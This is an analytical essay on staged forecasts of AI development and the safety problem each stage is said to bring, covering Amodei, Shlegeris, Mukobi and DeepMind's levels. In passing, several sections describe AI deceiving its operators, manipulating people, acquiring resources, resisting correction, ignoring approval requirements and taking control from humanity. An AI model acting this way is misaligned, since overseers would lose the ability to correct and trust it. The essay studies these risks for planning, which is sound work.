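# Dividing AI development into stages: forecasts of successive eras and the safety priorities drawn from them

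## What a staged account of AI development claims

A staged account of AI development is a forecast that divides the coming years into periods and identifies the safety problem that will matter most in each. Such accounts usually also recommend what researchers, companies or governments should work on now, on the grounds that a different problem is coming and will need different preparations.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a staged account of AI risk to a subcommittee of the United States Senate in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks into three groups by time. Short-term risks, which were already present or about to be, included biased output, breaches of privacy and copyright, and misinformation. Medium-term risks would follow in two to three years, when AI systems might have become good enough at science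 and engineering for people to use them to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. Long-term risks, to which he gave no date, would come as systems gained autonomy and the ability to act on the world directly. People might then have trouble controlling them, and at the extreme a sufficiently powerful system could threaten humanity as a whole.

Amodei asked the senators to focus mainly on medium-term risks because they posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). He wanted the government to keep advanced chips and trained models from bad actors, require new models to pass safety tests that gave top priority to national security risks such as biological weapons, and fund research on how to test models, a science he described as in its infancy. He thought the long-term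 risks were too abstract and distant for direct policy, and suggested it might be best to approach them through nearer risks that would serve as practice.

The testimony has all four parts of a staged account: stages (or eras) in a definite order, a dominant safety problem for each stage, a recommendation, and a boundary marker. The dominant problem is the one that deserves the most attention during its stage, and the boundary marker is the observable feature that shows one stage has given way to the next. Amodei's marker is a capability, though he gives it as a date. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, which take specialist expertise and can't be found on Google or in a textbook. The models of 2023 supplied some of those steps, incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated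 that models might supply all of them in two to three years.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a staged account to plan his own career in *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023). His "early game" was the time before interest in AI became mainstream, and he thought it had just ended. In the "midgame", interest is mainstream but human-level AI is not imminent. In the "endgame", AI companies see themselves as building models that will soon transform the world and that could take it over. For planning, he assumed the midgame would last four more years, less than his median estimate, and the endgame three. He concluded that speculative research into new safety techniques belonged in the midgame, since by the endgame there might be time only to apply techniques that were nearly ready.

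### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. This definition sets no upper limit on capability, and people use the term for anything from an advanced chatbot to a system beyond human comprehension. Both *Four Phases of AGI* and Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* therefore divide AGI into grades. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all people across a wide range of tasks.

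Transformative AI is AI that radically changes society, whatever its level of intelligence. Researchers adopted the term partly because they found "superintelligence" and "AGI" vague and wanted a concept tied to AI's effects on the world. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions of the term and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous, so two forecasts of "transformative AI" may be about different things. Some writers of staged accounts instead define the term by capability, as AI that can stand in for people in most remote work, including AI research.

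Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of a report on AGI safety and security, distinguishes the two by whether the adversary is the user, as in misuse, or the AI, as in misalignment. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, adds that there is no clear way to regain control.

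Misalignment, a fault in an AI system, often appears together with loss of control, a condition of the people around it. But a misaligned model that its operators can still switch off has not caused a loss of control. When a stage could begin therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster puts "misalignment" or "loss of control" in it.

### The argument in four premises

Staged accounts differ a good deal in their details, but the argument that carries a reader from forecast to recommendation is roughly the same in all of them:

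1. AI development falls into distinguishable stages.
2. Each stage has a dominant safety problem.
3. Forecasters can foresee the order in which the stages, and so the problems, will come.
4. Knowing the next problem should change what people work on now.

For the first premise to hold, something observable has to differ between the stages, and writers have picked very different things. Amodei's underlying marker is a capability of models. Shlegeris's marker for the endgame is partly what companies believe they are building. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay for AI strategy researchers, uses a quantity. Its "early period" ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research, with AI help, reaches 100 times today's level. The essay's eyeballed guess is five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15.

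"Dominant" in the second premise is comparative. Nobody in this literature claims that the other problems vanish, and Amodei wanted his tests to cover bias and privacy as well as weapons. He also noted that some concerns, such as the effect of AI on jobs, fit no single period and would probably take a different form in each. The dominant problem does not have to be the worst one, either. In his testimony, Amodei placed the gravest outcome in the long term but put the medium term first because its risks were both severe and near.

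Some writers rank the stages themselves as well as the problems within them. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks at which level of capability people must invest most in safety to stay safe from misaligned AI. He calls this required investment the "safety tax". He thinks it is low for early AGI, because systems about as smart as humans have few ways to threaten humanity's existence. It peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, because that is when automated work on making AI more capable could most easily outpace automated work on making it safe. It has probably fallen again by the time of strong superintelligence, since people and AI systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). He says he is not very confident in this picture.

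On this point Shlegeris's account is closer to Cotton-Barratt's than to Amodei's. He sees much the same danger in the midgame and the endgame, but thinks the kind of work that can still help changes. Such an account requires only a weak version of the second premise, because its recommendation would hold even if the leading problem never changed.

The third premise concerns the order in which problems arrive, and it can hold even if every date is wrong. Amodei based it on extrapolation. He told the senators that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. Together, those figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year.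 He inferred from this growth that policy should aim at where the technology would be in two to three years. But the trend only describes the pace of progress. To predict the order of problems, a forecaster must also claim that systems will be able to help a person build a weapon before they become difficult for people to control.

The fourth premise moves the argument from what will happen to what people should do. The same forecast can support starting work earlier or postponing it. If a safety measure has a long lead time, meaning that it takes years to develop, people have to start while an earlier problem still has most of the attention. *Which questions can’t we punt?* recommends deferring much of the thinking about superintelligence, space governance and the welfare of AI systems, because later researchers will have AI help and a better view of the facts. By default, it postpones a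 late-stage question unless there is an active reason to take it up now, but it also advises a quick first-pass answer as a hedge against misjudging what can wait.

The second premise makes no sense without the first, and the third presupposes both. A person could accept the first three and still reject the fourth, for example because they think the work that suits the present problem is also the best available preparation for the next one. A person could also hold the fourth while remaining unsure of the third, which is close to the position of the research organisation Forethought. Its *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that knowing which AI-driven changes come first should alter priorities, but expresses more confidence that the sequence matters than in its own tentative answers about what the sequence will be.

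### Histories, concurrent steps and single dates

Readers can easily mistake several other kinds of writing about AI for staged accounts, because these also use periods or steps, or rely on forecasts.

Histories of the AI safety field often divide its past into eras. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) distinguishes three. Until about 2000, thought about dangerous AI was mostly speculation. Writers then began to reason more formally, using tools from decision theory and picturing advanced AI as a rational agent maximising some goal. This second era culminated in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The third began shortly afterwards, when deep learning gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like and made far more of their work empirical. These eras mark changes in how people studied the problem, and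 historians can check them against published work. A staged account divides the future, mostly by what AI systems will be able to do or what people will do with them, and the neat division of the field's past is no evidence that the technology will develop in distinct eras.

Other frameworks do assign a problem to each step, but the steps overlap. One divides AI development into training, deployment and diffusion through society. It places misalignment in training, when a system acquires its aims; misuse in deployment, when users get access to the system; and systemic harms in diffusion, when whole economies and armies come to depend on it. Every system goes through all three steps, but a company can be training its next system while customers use the last one and industries are still adjusting to the one before that. All three problems can therefore occur at once. The order applies to each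 system separately, so it gives no reason to expect AI development as a whole to go through a period of misalignment and then one of misuse.

Plain lists of risks resemble staged accounts even less. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind name four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrate on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) groups bad outcomes into families such as catastrophic misuse, catastrophic misalignment with loss of control, and the concentration of power among a few people, and explicitly presents them as scenarios that are not mutually exclusive. Neither list puts its risks in the order they are expected to arise. A staged account can include the same risks, but it has to add that order and justify it.

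Forecasts of a single date also leave out the order of events. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that she expects that in the early 2030s AI will be better than the best human experts at any remote computer task. Two people could agree on that date and disagree about everything before it. Forethought describes three possible paths to AGI. On the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, so AGI arrives in a world much like the present one. On the second, AI first speeds up the whole economy, and by the time AGI appears many people have lost their jobs and different groups may hold power. On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, and AGI arrives in a society that understands its situation better, or worse if the systems mislead their users. Lizka Vaintrob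 and her two co-authors think that understanding these early changes would guide action at least as well as understanding when AGI will arrive. Vaintrob warns that if people plan for AGI in an otherwise unchanged world and are wrong, most of their preparation could be close to worthless.

### Who writes staged accounts, and for whom

People who build AI systems write some of the best-known accounts. Amodei spoke to senators as the head of a company that trains such systems, and told them that its position at the frontier helped it foresee risks. Because he was addressing legislators, he recommended laws, agencies and budgets. Sam Bowman, then a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) about what a developer would have to get right before and after transformative AI arrives.

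Independent safety researchers write for their colleagues and sometimes, like Shlegeris, for themselves. They advise on which techniques to study and whether to do that work inside an AI company. Forecasters and strategy writers such as Cotton-Barratt and the Forethought group write for a wider readership, including people who decide which technologies to speed up and which questions to leave for later. Governance writers carry ideas between these groups and government. *Four Phases of AGI*, for instance, is meant for decision-makers without a technical background.

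How clear and accurate the boundaries between stages need to be depends on who uses them. If Shlegeris misjudged the length of the midgame, he could revise his plans the following year. A statute that applies once a system crosses some threshold needs a marker that both regulators and companies can recognise, and a legislature cannot amend the statute every time a forecast proves wrong.

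## Which safety problem is assigned to which stage

Researchers were sorting AI risks by time before Amodei did. In the 2010s, many divided AI safety into two categories. "Short-term" (or "near-term") safety dealt with systems already in use or close to it, and with problems like privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes. "Long-term" safety dealt with AI that might one day match or surpass people.

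In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes this sentence, which in effect assigns harm that people do with AI to the first stage and loss of control to the second.

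Russell and Tegmark then wrote a research agenda with Dewey, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which has the same two parts but doesn't fit that sequence very well. It groups short-term work on making AI systems robust under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity means making sure the specification was the right one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with instructions to clean up as much dirt as possible can dump its load and clean it up again. Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control means letting people correct it once it is running.

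All four headings return in the long-term half of the agenda. Validity now includes the difficulty of giving a powerful system human values, which nobody can write down in full. Security now includes "containers" for a system that might itself do harm. For control, the short-term example is a car returning control to its driver, and the long-term example is a system that lets people switch it off. The same problems persist throughout the agenda, taking new forms as systems become more capable. Failures of validity could do more harm, though Russell and colleagues leave open whether security as a whole will become easier or harder. This view of persistent problems is weaker, and more plausible, than the premise that each stage has its own dominant problem.

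The labels also caused confusion because, as Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, people used them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects on society are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. One writer they cite defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. A problem can then be near on one scale and far on another. For example, unfair decisions by today's algorithms might worsen inequality irreversibly, a long-term effect of a present capability that doesn't fit neatly into a two-part division. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in roughly this area, mainly because others had neglected it.

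The most pointed criticism is about timing. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, objects that the phrase "long-term safety" implied existential risk was far off. The essayist never shared that assumption, and thinks AI capable of ending humanity may arrive within a few years, which would make the gravest "long-term" risk a near-term one. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, a forum essay, similarly argues that people don't need to care about distant generations to worry about existential risk, because several well-known ideas associated with concern for the far future imply that the risk is concentrated before about 2100.

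AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) still distinguishes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks. It takes all four seriously but argues against focusing only on AGI, because highly capable models already need urgent governance.

### Risks by capability and autonomy

One way to avoid the calendar problem is to name stages after what AI systems can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), partly modelling their levels on those engineers use for driving automation. They rate systems on performance and on generality, the range of tasks a system can handle.

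Morris and colleagues define five levels of performance by comparing a system with people. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group includes only people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn that rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI, although those systems were already Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code. They rated AlphaFold as Superhuman at one narrow task, predicting the shapes of proteins.

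The risks in the table below belong to a second scale, which has six levels of autonomy. The third column gives the capability that Morris and colleagues think is likely to make each level workable.

| Autonomy level | Division of labour | Capability likely to unlock it | Example risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts of it | Competent narrow AI | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
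| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI; Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI; Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, including one-sided relationships; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and people guide it or do parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs; widespread ennui; decline of human exceptionalism |
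| 5: Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI; superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues present the entries in the last column as examples of risks that each level introduces, so a row shows when a problem first appears. The table does not imply that over-trust ends when level 3 begins, or that misalignment matters more than concentration of power at level 5.

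They attach other risks to the performance levels. Expert AGI probably disrupts the economy, as AI becomes able to replace people in one industry after another, but it also probably reduces the earlier risk of systems getting their tasks wrong. Most concerns about human extinction belong to Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. An AI that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal.

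Morris and colleagues think that risks at levels below Expert AGI "likely stem more from human actions". This is the closest they come to assigning misuse to the early stages, but their claim is more cautious and broader, since it covers accidental and incidental actions as well as malicious ones. They offer no data for it, and they say that a more complete analysis of the risks at each level still has to be done.

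The claim also covers a long period, because a system counts as Expert AGI only when it reaches the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks. A system could be superhuman at breaking into computers and still rate as Competent overall. Morris and colleagues allow for this unevenness, and warn that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter for safety. Strong knowledge of chemical engineering, for example, might be dangerous in a system that has not yet acquired strong ethical reasoning. That danger depends on the mix of skills, which the overall level does not show. Morris and colleagues also mention a risk that depends on speed and so fits no level. International relations might become unstable if AI moves from one level to the next faster than regulation or diplomacy can adapt.

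In the last row of the table, Morris and colleagues list misalignment as one of the two risks for level 5. Yet they say their definition of a level 5 agent implicitly assumes that it can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. The sensible reading is that misalignment becomes a serious risk when people give a system full autonomy because they wrongly believe it meets this condition.

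### Autonomy as a design choice

On that reading, the risk depends on a decision as well as on capability. Morris and colleagues accept this. They say greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not determine it, and a developer could build AGI and choose not to let it act autonomously. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build a framework on this point in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an AI agent as a software system that takes actions in some environment, such as a computer desktop, and its autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement.

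They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that capability doesn't determine the level, they imagine an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. It also gets the same request each time, for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

As an operator, the user does the planning, and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, divides up the work, and can take over any part at any time. As a consultant, the user advises the agent when asked, while the agent plans and carries out the work over a longer period. The user can also comment, request changes or pause the agent, but may have no way to take direct control.

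An agent with low capability can still have high autonomy. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

Feng and colleagues make clear that these are thought experiments. They establish only that developers have a choice, and are little evidence of what developers will choose. Feng and colleagues observe that research on agents still focuses on automating tasks, probably in part because the standard benchmarks measure how accurately an agent completes a task by itself.

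Still, the objection seriously weakens any staged account that infers the dominant problem from capability alone. Two companies with equally capable models could give them very different amounts of freedom at the same time, and one company could do the same with two of its products. We can use a forecast of capability to estimate when a high level of autonomy might become workable for difficult tasks, but not when people will grant it or to which systems.

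The objection has a limit, however. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as an agent's *capacity* to operate without external guidance, which is something to measure rather than decide. Both definitions are useful, because an agent can have the capacity but lack the permission. Requiring approval for every action protects people only if the agent respects that requirement, which is in doubt for a badly misaligned and very capable system. The design choice therefore matters most while systems are still fairly easy to restrain, and a staged account that puts loss of control last could accommodate that choice by saying so.

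### The four phases

Gabriel Mukobi, a researcher in AI governance and safety, posted *Four Phases of AGI* to an online forum on 5 August 2024. His phases resemble the performance levels of Morris and colleagues, but he links them more closely to risks because he wants decision-makers to choose different interventions for each phase.

The first phase is below-human AGI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task but are on average worse at them than people. They repeat biases and falsehoods from their training data and produce toxic language, and people can misuse them to spread disinformation, commit personalised fraud or learn how to build weapons. The second is human-level AGI, which can do a wide range of the valuable tasks that people normally do. Its risks are job losses, dependence on AI workers and concentration of power, since a company or government might double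 its effective workforce within weeks. Some of these systems might also automate AI research and quickly bring on the next phase.

Moderately superhuman AGI does things that observers say no person they know of could have done. Mukobi sees a "substantial loss of control risk" in this phase, because such systems may be very good at manipulating people, exploiting security flaws and acquiring resources. People would still have a chance against these systems, but none against superintelligent AGI, the last phase. He thinks the specific dangers of that last phase are hard to predict, just as a spectator who knows a grandmaster will beat a novice can't predict the moves. The only protection is to have already solved alignment, so that no conflict arises.

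Matching a safety problem to a stage is more informative for some stages than for others. Mukobi suggests defining the last stage, superintelligence, as the point at which a system would win a struggle against all of humanity. It is then true by definition that superintelligence could take control. The assignments to earlier stages are forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. AI could reach human level without concentrating power, for instance if many competing companies and countries had it at once.

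Mukobi agrees with Morris and colleagues on much of the order. Both place misuse among the early problems, mass job loss at around the level of human experts, and loss of control or misalignment at the stage when AI is far more capable than most people. They disagree about concentration of power. Mukobi expects it to become serious with human-level systems, because of the wealth that rapid deployment would create. Morris and colleagues list it beside misalignment at the highest level of autonomy, which they expect only Exceptional AGI or superintelligence to make possible. The disagreement affects which institutions to prepare first, and neither side tests its answer against evidence.

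Mukobi dates the phases under one view he thinks possible. The below-human phase would run from the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 until 2025, the human-level phase from 2025 to 2028, and the moderately superhuman phase from 2028 to 2035, with superintelligence after that. Late 2026 would fall in the human-level phase. He assumes that investment and development continue at their 2024 rate and that no external bottleneck slows them.

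One reader of the post agreed with the order of the stages but expected them to pass much faster. This reader expected human-level AGI between 2025 and 2027, moderately superhuman AGI 4 to 12 months later, and superintelligence 1 to 8 months after that, because a large population of human-level AI researchers might quickly find the necessary algorithms. The time from the start of the human-level phase to the start of superintelligence is about ten years in Mukobi's forecast and 5 to 20 months in the reader's. The phase in which people might still win or lose control shrinks from seven years to less than one. With so little time, work on preventing loss of control could hardly wait until that phase began.

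In the post, Mukobi also suggests that people disagree about AI risk because they expect progress to stop at different points, and that each camp worries about the last phase it expects to see. Sceptics who think AI will stay below human level concentrate on fairness, biased data and limited misuse. People who expect a plateau at human level may regard job losses as the worst case, and he suspects that many non-technical policymakers are in this group. A smaller group thinks AI will surpass individuals but never humanity as a whole, so governments can control it as they control corporations. Those who expect superintelligence think somebody will have to solve alignment first.

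This explains some disagreements well. It implies that a sceptic and a pessimist might assign the same problems to the same phases and differ only about how many phases there will be. But other disagreements have different causes. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by using survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Bostrom's argument had never depended on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk now. Moral views also matter, since someone who thinks society should help its worst-off members first may work on unfair algorithms whatever they believe about superintelligence.

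### Overlap between stages

However problems are assigned to stages, a later one can interfere with an earlier one. Suppose an account has researchers solve alignment first and leaves to a second phase the question of how states, companies and ideologies will shape what AI is for. Those states, companies and ideologies already influence the first phase. People who see AGI as a contest with a rival country have a reason to build it quickly, which leaves less time for alignment, and they may overestimate how much say they will have over the result. Political competition may therefore determine how long researchers have to work on alignment, even if they leave the political problem for later.

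The published research doesn't follow a sequence either. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what safety researchers had studied. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and closed the search on 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383.

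They sorted the papers into eight types of risk, and a paper could count under more than one:

| Type of risk | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring, including opaque models | 72 |
| Misspecified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with human preferences | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration by learning agents | 54 |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
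| Conditions that change over time | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour, such as tampering with rewards or resisting correction | 20 |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the usual contrast between concrete near-term problems and remote existential ones oversimplifies the field. Researchers use some of the same concepts for both, particularly in reinforcement learning (training by reward), where work on resisting attacks and keeping agents correctable applies over several time horizons. Russell and his co-authors likewise used the same four headings for short-term and long-term research.

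The review is limited evidence against staged accounts. It shows that researchers study many problems in parallel, which no writer of a staged account denies. Its counts measure attention, which may be badly distributed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the sample leaves out most preprints and company research, and all discussion on the forums where much of the writing about advanced AI appears. They also excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, which probably removed much work on policy and on criminal misuse. The review supports the narrower conclusion that people who divide AI development into stages can't assume researchers have finished with one problem, or ignored the next, just because they place the two problems in different periods.

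### Four meanings of "dominant"

Some of the disagreement over which problem dominates a stage comes from different uses of the word "dominant". A writer might mean the most likely harm, the gravest harm, the most neglected problem or the most useful one to work on. These can differ widely, as they did in the below-human phase when Mukobi posted his essay in August 2024.

The most likely harm was biased, false or toxic output, which chatbots were already producing. The most serious harm he lists for that phase was help with building weapons. It was much less likely on any given day, but a single case might kill a great many people.

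The most neglected problem is harder to identify. In the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, undesirable behaviour had the fewest papers, with 20 compared to 110 for noisy data. A count that included online forums might well give a different answer. Mukobi judged neglect by public discussion instead, and thought people talked least about the moderately superhuman phase.

He also thought that phase was the most useful to work on. He argued that governance takes a long time to put in place, so it might already be too late to design ideal rules for below-human or human-level systems, but there was still time to prepare for the systems after them. He also thought the outcome of that phase was still undecided, because people would have a chance of keeping moderately superhuman systems under control. He sketched a plan in which developers stay below the capability level at which a misaligned system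 would be disastrous, and researchers gradually raise that level with better safety techniques until they make real progress on alignment.

In a single phase, then, the four meanings pick out at least three different problems, and two of the meanings pick out problems whose worst effects would come in a later phase. "The dominant problem of this stage" can mean the problem that will do the damage during the stage or the problem people should be working on during it. Staged accounts often switch between these two senses without notice. Evidence about when each harm will occur identifies only the problem in the first sense, so it isn't enough to support a recommendation about what to work on now.

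Writers also prefer one meaning to another for different reasons. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between working on extreme effects and working on well-understood ones is a central cause of the split between the near-term and long-term camps. Russell and colleagues justify attention to a grave harm that may be unlikely by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium if the chance of a fire is more than negligible, even though most houses never burn down. The comparison supports modest spending, but it doesn't show that the gravest problem should get the largest share of the field's effort.

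People often choose which problem to work on by asking how important it is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. A contributor to *The basic argument for AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI risk is neither neglected nor tractable, because large companies, governments and universities already take it seriously and nobody can do research on AGI before it exists. The first point treats AI risk as a single problem, but one part of it could have only 20 papers even if the field as a whole is funded. The second is too sweeping, since Russell and his co-authors named work that researchers could start immediately, such as the theory of systems that accept being switched off. But the contributor is right that neglectedness and tractability depend on what other people are doing and what techniques exist,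 which can change within a stage. If enough researchers move to the problem described as dominant in a staged account, that problem will no longer be neglected, even though no new stage has begun.

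## Where one stage ends and the next begins

Accounts that divide AI development into stages use at least five kinds of boundary marker: how well AI systems perform compared with people, how much autonomy they have, how much AI research they carry out, which safeguards they require, and how developers train them. The choice of marker affects when a forecaster says a new stage has begun, because the markers change at different times. Some are also hard to observe.

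### Five candidate markers

Performance relative to people is a common marker of where a stage begins, and both Mukobi's phases and the levels of Morris and colleagues depend on it. It is harder to apply than to state, because a system's rank against people varies from task to task and somebody has to decide which tasks count. Autonomy is a weak marker for a different reason. As Feng and colleagues argued, developers largely choose how much of it a system has.

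Training method seems to offer a clearer boundary. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. A year later, developers of all the major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The research institute Epoch AI warns in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that this division isn't perfectly clean. Over the same few months, developers used more computation to produce each answer, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, so it is hard to say what a forecaster should look for as a sign of the next stage.

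The share of research that AI does is the marker closest to many people's worries about rapid self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied it inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR learned that research there advanced mainly through people working with AI assistance, and much less through fully autonomous work. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If a forecaster had set the boundary at a tenfold speed-up, Anthropic would be past it by the employees' highest estimates but far short of it by METR's.

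Companies' formal assessments can have similar problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that its conclusion lacked adequate support, partly because the report used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

The last marker is the set of safeguards a model needs. Anthropic ties dangerous capabilities to required protections on a scale of AI Safety Levels. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that, under the company's 2025 policy, a model would need stronger security if it could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical and biological weapons. The ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would require a similar response. A move to stronger safeguards could therefore mean either a misuse problem or a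 sudden change in the speed of AI research.

Somebody also has to decide whether a model has crossed a safeguard marker. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic appeared to have already passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration", in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had not yet given its own answer. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on the company's position within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

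Even within one company, therefore, the markers did not all indicate the same stage. At Anthropic, the pace of progress had roughly doubled, people still directed most of the research, and the company's place on its own scale was unsettled.

### Kuznets's three tests

Economists had a similar argument in the 1960s, after W. W. Rostow divided economic growth into five stages. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963), Simon Kuznets regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from traditional growth. His tests for any theory of stages come down to three. Each stage must have testable characteristics that set it apart from the others. The theory must explain how each stage arises from the one before and leads to the next. It must also state which cases it covers.

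A division by capability, like Mukobi's four phases, does reasonably well on the first half of the first test, since researchers can compare a system with people on any task they can score. It does worse on distinctiveness, because if a later stage differs from an earlier one only by a higher score, it is just a continuation of that stage.

A quantity can still distinguish one stage from another. Kuznets listed a high and sustained rise in output per person as a characteristic of modern growth. This set modern economies apart because traditional ones had not sustained such a rise. The equivalent for AI might be a lasting change in the rate of progress, or systems becoming able to do a whole type of work without help.

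On the second test, the usual explanation for rising capability is more chips, faster chips and better algorithms, as Amodei told the senators. But this applies equally before and after every boundary, so it doesn't explain why one stage should give way to another. Mukobi is more specific about how the human-level phase ends, suggesting that some human-level systems might automate AI research.

There is now some evidence for that mechanism. Infobae reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. METR stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain, and before publication Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. I would give the mechanism some weight, but not enough to use it to date a boundary between stages.

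The third test, whether a theory says what its stages apply to, is the easiest to pass, but writers often skip it. Rostow's stages applied to countries. Stages of AI could apply to the best system in the world, the systems most people use, one company, or one kind of task, and each choice gives a different answer about when a stage begins. METR's estimate, for instance, covers a single company and includes models that the public cannot use.

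### A chosen line or a break in the trend

Suppose a capability score y rises steadily, so that y = a + bt, where t is time in years, a is the score at t = 0, and b is the gain per year. If a forecaster puts the boundary between two stages at a score of L, the curve reaches it at t = (L − a)/b. The score rises at the same rate before and after that date, and a different L gives a different date. In a real break, b changes, and the forecaster has to estimate the date of the change from the data.

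A chosen line can still be a good boundary if something else changes there. Air can cool smoothly past 0°C on a winter night, but puddles start to freeze once it does. Similarly, a model's knowledge of biology could rise smoothly until the model can supply the last missing step in making a weapon. The forecaster has to give evidence about that step, because the curve alone doesn't show it.

If a stage is defined by a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the date it begins depends on which score is chosen. Epoch AI built the index to combine many benchmarks, because models usually reach the top of any single one within one to three years, too soon for longer comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. On the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models, the frontier reached 150 in August 2025, 155 in December and 160 in April 2026. The line gives no reason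 to prefer one of these as the start of a new stage.

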